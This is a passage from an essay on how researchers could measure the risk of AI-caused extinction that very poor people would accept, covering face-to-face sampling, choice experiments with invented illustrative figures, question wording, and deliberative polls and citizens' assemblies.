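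If we assume that support among people offline is within 20 points of support among people online, the range for national support narrows to between 49 and 71 percent. But the poll provides no evidence for that assumption. Pollsters often weight responses to match the census on age, sex and education, which works only if people offline think like people online of the same age, sex and education. Without such assumptions, the range for the extremely poor, nearly all of whom may be offline, is close to 0 to 100 percent.

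The alternative is a face-to-face probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. Researchers draw census areas at random, giving larger areas a larger chance. In each area they list the households, pick some at random, and then pick one adult at random from each. If that person is out, the interviewer comes back later. Interviewing whoever is at home at midday would be cheaper, but it would pick up too many old, sick and unemployed people, and the argument predicts that they will answer differently from others.

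Interviewing people in person is slow and expensive. Interviewers have to travel, so they usually question several people in each village, and neighbours tend to think alike. If they interview 20 people per village and answers within a village are mildly similar (a correlation of 0.05), 2,000 interviews provide about as much information as 1,000 interviews with people picked at random from the whole population.

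The extremely poor are also a minority in most countries. If one adult in ten is extremely poor, finding 1,000 of them takes about 10,000 interviews, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative $40 each. In districts where four adults in ten are extremely poor, 2,500 interviews would be enough. Researchers can concentrate on such districts, as long as they also interview some people elsewhere and weight each group by its share of the population.

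Household samples still miss people who live on the street, in refugee camps or in workers' hostels. They also miss hospital patients, who are central to this argument, so researchers would need a separate sample from hospitals and clinics.

### From choices to an accepted risk

An interviewer could ask Esnart what chance of everyone's death she would accept, but few people have such a number in mind. In a discrete choice experiment, people instead choose repeatedly between packages that differ in several ways. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) uses this method to find out which ethical principles people care about most in AI systems, and explains the reasoning behind it. Researchers can't observe how much a person values each package, but she picks the one she values more, so from many choices they can work out how much each feature matters.

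For superintelligence, the packages would vary the chance that everyone dies, the years of life gained, the change in income, the delay before the launch and the chance that the benefits reach the respondent's family. One option would always be no launch. Suppose 1,000 people consider offers that would each add 20 years to their lives, with these invented results:

| Offer | Share who prefer it to no launch |
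|---|---|
| Launch now, 2% risk, benefits certain to reach you | 75% |
| Launch now, 10% risk, benefits certain to reach you | 25% |
| Launch now, 2% risk, 1 in 2 chance that they reach you | 60% |
| Launch in ten years, 2% risk, benefits certain to reach you | 67% |

Three in four people choose the launch at a 2 percent risk, but only one in four choose it at 10 percent. The odds in favour therefore fall ninefold, from 3:1 to 1:3, over eight percentage points. If each added point of risk cuts the odds by the same factor, they fall threefold over the first four points and are even at 6 percent. Researchers could call that the group's accepted risk.

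If the benefits have only a 1 in 2 chance of reaching people, the odds are 1.5 to 1 at a 2 percent risk and become even at about 3.5 percent. Unequal access therefore cuts the accepted risk by almost half.

The last offer bears on how fast to go. At a 2 percent risk, people favour a launch in ten years by two to one. They would favour an immediate launch by the same margin if its risk were about 3.5 percent. So this group would rather wait if ten years of safety work would cut the risk from 5 percent to 2, but would rather launch now if it would only cut the risk from 3 percent to 2.

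In a real experiment, all the features would vary at once, and researchers would fit a statistical model to thousands of choices. Including income as a feature would let them test Jones's idea that poor people take more risk because they need the money. If he is right, offering a higher income should sway poor respondents more than comfortable ones.

An average can also obscure disagreement within a group. An accepted risk of 6 percent might mean that everyone's limit is near 6 percent, or that half the group would refuse any risk and the other half would accept almost any. IDinsight's *Beneficiary Preferences* describes early trials in poor communities in which some respondents would not trade lives against money at all, and most of these favoured saving lives. Researchers cannot calculate an accepted risk for such people and should report how many there are.

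It also matters whether people are choosing for themselves or for everyone. IDinsight's 2019 survey in Ghana and Kenya asked people to choose between programmes for their community, and also asked about their own lives. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* reports what 1,820 people, whose consumption averaged $329 a year, said they would pay to reduce the risk of death for themselves and their children. Their answers implied a value of a statistical life of $66,795 to $90,453, after adjusting for local prices. That is around a hundred times the $769 that Kremer and colleagues inferred from how far Kenyan families walked to cleaner springs. The two figures use different price adjustments and concern different risks, but a gap this large suggests that researchers should use more than one method and publish all the results.

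People may also be more willing to risk other people's lives than those people are to risk their own. IDinsight's *High Level Results Summary* (2018) reports that 60 percent of 158 people in a pilot chose a cash transfer for one household over saving the life of one 60-year-old. This result doesn't show how much risk a 60-year-old would take with their own life, so researchers should compare old people's answers about their own lives with everyone's answers about the community.

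The closest experiment on AI concerns regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States pairs of hypothetical rules. The rules differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first. The preference was modest in India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

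Respondents with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than other respondents. This is the opposite of what the argument from having little to lose predicts, but it is weak evidence against that argument. Lundgren and Tallberg did not hold people's beliefs about the danger constant, and those who saw AI as riskier cared more about safety. They matched their samples to each country on age, gender and education but not on poverty. They also put no number on "safety", so their results don't show what risk of extinction anyone would accept.

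### Small probabilities, wording and politeness

Many people find percentages confusing, in rich countries as well as poor ones. When Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer (2001) tested well-educated Americans, between 16 and 20 percent got the simplest questions about risk wrong, such as which of 1, 5 and 10 percent is the largest risk.

A survey could overstate how much risk poor people would accept if many of them misunderstand the question. Suppose that half the sample doesn't understand it and guesses, and that 10 percent of the rest would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction. Half of the guessers will accept the risk by chance, so 30 percent of the whole sample will seem to accept it. If guessing is more common among people with little schooling, the poor will seem to accept more risk than others even if their views are the same. Interviewers can check for guessing by including an offer that is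 worse than its alternative in every respect. People who often choose it are probably guessing.

Interviewers can use objects to ask people about probabilities. In rural Malawi, Adeline Delavande and Hans-Peter Kohler (2009) gave people ten beans and asked them to put more on a plate the more likely they thought an event was. Almost everyone gave consistent answers, for example by rating a trip to market within two weeks at least as likely as one within two days. Esnart could use the same method, but ten beans can't show a chance smaller than one in ten. To show a 1 percent risk, an interviewer would need a hundred beans, or a sheet of a hundred dots with one coloured.

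Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) asked Americans what they would pay to reduce much smaller risks. People who saw the risk as coloured dots among thousands of others said they would pay roughly in proportion to the size of the reduction. Among people shown no picture, the size of the reduction made little difference to the answers. Researchers would have to test whether such pictures work as well for people who never went to school.

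The wording of a question can reverse a survey's result. In the Tanzanian gas survey, a strong majority said yes when interviewers asked whether the gas should make fuel and electricity cheaper. When they asked people to choose between cheaper electricity and selling the gas to pay for other things, a majority preferred to sell it, according to IGC's *Can deliberative democracy cure Tanzania's resource curse?*. Asking whether AI should cure diseases sooner would produce a large majority for speed. Even a question that mentions both sides can tilt the answer, because "a 95 percent chance that everyone survives" sounds better than "a 5 percent chance that everyone dies". Researchers should give each version to a random half of the sample and report both results.

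Translation adds another source of error, so one translator needs to put the questions into Chichewa and another needs to put them back into English. *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2022) provides English versions of every question that Tanzanians heard in Kiswahili, so readers can judge the wording.

Respondents may also say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. In Sierra Leone, Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2015) asked people to divide money between themselves and someone else. Participants gave 19 percent more when a white foreigner was present. An interviewer who seems to represent a technology company, a foreign charity or the government could influence answers about AI in the same way. It would help to use local interviewers who don't know which answer the researchers expect, and to let people mark their choices in private.

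### Giving people time to learn

Even a well-worded survey records first reactions, since most poor people have never thought about superintelligence. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what people would think if they had a proper chance to consider a subject. A representative sample meets for a day or two, learns about the issue, questions experts from all sides and then answers a poll (WOSU, 2015). The juries of farmers in India and Mali worked in a similar way, but they were too small to show what share of a population would reach the same view.

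The Tanzanian experiment is the best model for a study of AI, partly because many experts had doubted that poor, rural voters could contribute to a technical debate about gas. As the Center for Global Development explains, researchers polled a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people and brought 400 of them together for two days. The participants watched educational videos, talked in small groups and questioned specialists. The researchers then polled them again, along with people they hadn't invited. 3ie adds that another group received information but did not join the discussions.

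Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017) found in *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* that discussion changed people's views, but information alone had no significant effect. So a leaflet or a short explanation on the doorstep may not be enough to reveal Esnart's informed preference. The participants' new views also didn't spread to others in their communities. A deliberative poll therefore estimates what a community would think after discussion, which may differ from what most of its members think, even after the poll.

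Researchers have already held deliberative polls on AI in poorer countries. In October 2024, Stanford researchers and the technology company Meta brought together about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with about 1,000 others as a comparison group. The participants considered 19 proposals about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. They mostly favoured proposals that gave users control, such as letting them choose whether an agent remembers their past behaviour. Participants in several countries became considerably more positive about AI's benefits.

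These participants were probably not very poor. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that large majorities of them had used AI before the event, whereas about a third of Indians and Nigerians told Pew a few months later that they had heard nothing about AI. The discussions took place in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, which would exclude a Nigerian who speaks only Hausa. The proposals also concerned product design and did not cover extinction risk.

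The choice of briefing could easily determine the result. In another deliberative poll, people became more supportive of using AI to place refugees, help the unemployed into work and decide on parole once they knew more about these uses, according to CDDRL. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the opposite kind of change after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Of the attendees who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment, and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimate and none raised it.

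The event included a two-sided conversation, and the 89 people who completed both surveys were not a random sample, because they had chosen to attend. But people new to the subject seem to be easy to persuade, and nearly everyone in a Malawian village would be new to it. Researchers could guard against this by having someone who shares Bostrom's view and someone who shares Häggström's each write part of the briefing, then randomising which part each group hears first. If the groups that hear one part first accept a 2 percent risk and the others accept 20 percent, the researchers have mostly measured how persuasive the first speaker was.

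### What happened in the Global Assembly

The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change tried to include very poor people from all over the world. They drew 100 points on the globe at random, giving more populated places a higher chance. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* says that local organisations near each point looked for four to six candidates, mostly by knocking on doors and talking to people in the street, to avoid favouring those with phones. A second lottery then picked 100 members from 675 candidates to match the world's population on sex, age, education, region and attitude to climate change. About a third of those chosen had never been to school or had left before age 12.

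The members met online for 68 hours over about eleven weeks and wrote a declaration for the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Of the 99 who took part, 98 stayed to the end, according to Global Assembly (2022). So people with little schooling will take part in a long discussion of a technical subject if they get enough support.

A research centre at the University of Canberra, one of the assembly's founding partners, led an evaluation and found that the selection was less random than the organisers had intended. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) report in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* that some local hosts recruited friends, colleagues or relatives of acquaintances. The pandemic made it impossible to knock on doors in many places, and one host in Latin America considered it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. People who know the staff of a local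 charity may be better connected than their neighbours, which is Táíwò's worry about who gets to take part.

Taking part was also much harder for some members than for others. One woman in South America rode a motorbike twelve kilometres to reach her host and translator, then travelled back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Almost two-thirds of the members needed a translator, and some translators shortened long stories to a sentence or added their own opinions. Every member received $600, which Esnart would take 240 days to spend. Paying people is fair because they lose income by attending, but a sum that large also gives them a reason to please the organisers.

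Many members treated the assembly as a class and the facilitator as their teacher. When members were recruited, 32 percent said that climate change was not a global crisis, yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they studied. Members may have changed their minds after hearing the evidence, or they may have kept quiet in front of the facilitator. The recruitment question may also have meant little to people who had barely heard of climate change. Radical criticism of capitalism was missing too, and Curato and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the expert committee had focused on what could happen within five years. An assembly on AI would probably not propose a ban if experts limited its discussion to how to launch superintelligence safely.

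A newer assembly on food and climate met online for 42 hours in 2026, with 105 people from more than 60 countries and territories. Rich Wilson, who works for the foundation behind it, writes in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) that support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points. He says nobody engineered the shift. He may be right, but checking would require comparing the members with similar people who had heard a different briefing.

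Assemblies of about 100 people are too small to measure preferences precisely. Even with perfect random selection, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and only about ten members would be extremely poor. Assemblies are better at revealing people's reasons, including ones that researchers hadn't thought to ask about.

Larger exercises are possible. Stanford's deliberative polling team has brought together more than 6,300 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual worlds, according to CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. For 2025 and 2026, a coalition planned a deliberative poll and smaller dialogues on AI with 10,000 people from over 100 countries, according to Democracy Without Borders. It intended the participants to match each country's population by age, gender and education. If it also recruited poor people in proportion, about 1,000 participants would live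 on less than $3 a day.

A study of superintelligence could combine these methods. In each of several countries, interviewers would visit 1,000 extremely poor and 1,000 better-off adults and give each of them the choice experiment. Some, chosen at random, would then spend a few days discussing the topic in their own language, others would only receive the information, and the rest would receive neither. Everyone would repeat the experiment a month later. After allowing for the tendency of people in the same village to answer alike, the researchers could detect a difference of about six percentage points between rich and poor in each country's first round.

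### What the answers would leave open

No respondent has lived for 1,400 years or seen a world with working superintelligence. In the study by Tsevat and colleagues, even close relatives misjudged how much time sick people would give up for better health, although the relatives knew what illness and health were like. Esnart can imagine thirty more years in her market town, but her answer about centuries of life in an unfamiliar world would be closer to a guess. If she accepts a 1 percent risk one month and a 30 percent risk the next, she may not have a settled preference for researchers to discover.

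Her answer also wouldn't tell engineers whether a particular launch is acceptable to her, because nobody knows the odds. She might accept a 3 percent risk that the interviewer states as fact, but refuse when she learns that some experts put it at 1 percent and others at 50.

The study would also not determine how much her preference should count. According to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*, GiveWell has used the answers from Ghana and Kenya since 2019 as one of several inputs when it compares saving lives with raising incomes. GiveWell decides how to spend donations, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk. Someone who believes that each person has a right to refuse and someone who believes in majority rule could accept every figure in the study and still disagree about whether to launch.

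Researchers should ask people which of these rules they prefer, because Esnart might accept a 6 percent risk for herself and still want her neighbour to have a veto. But researchers would then need a rule for combining those answers too.
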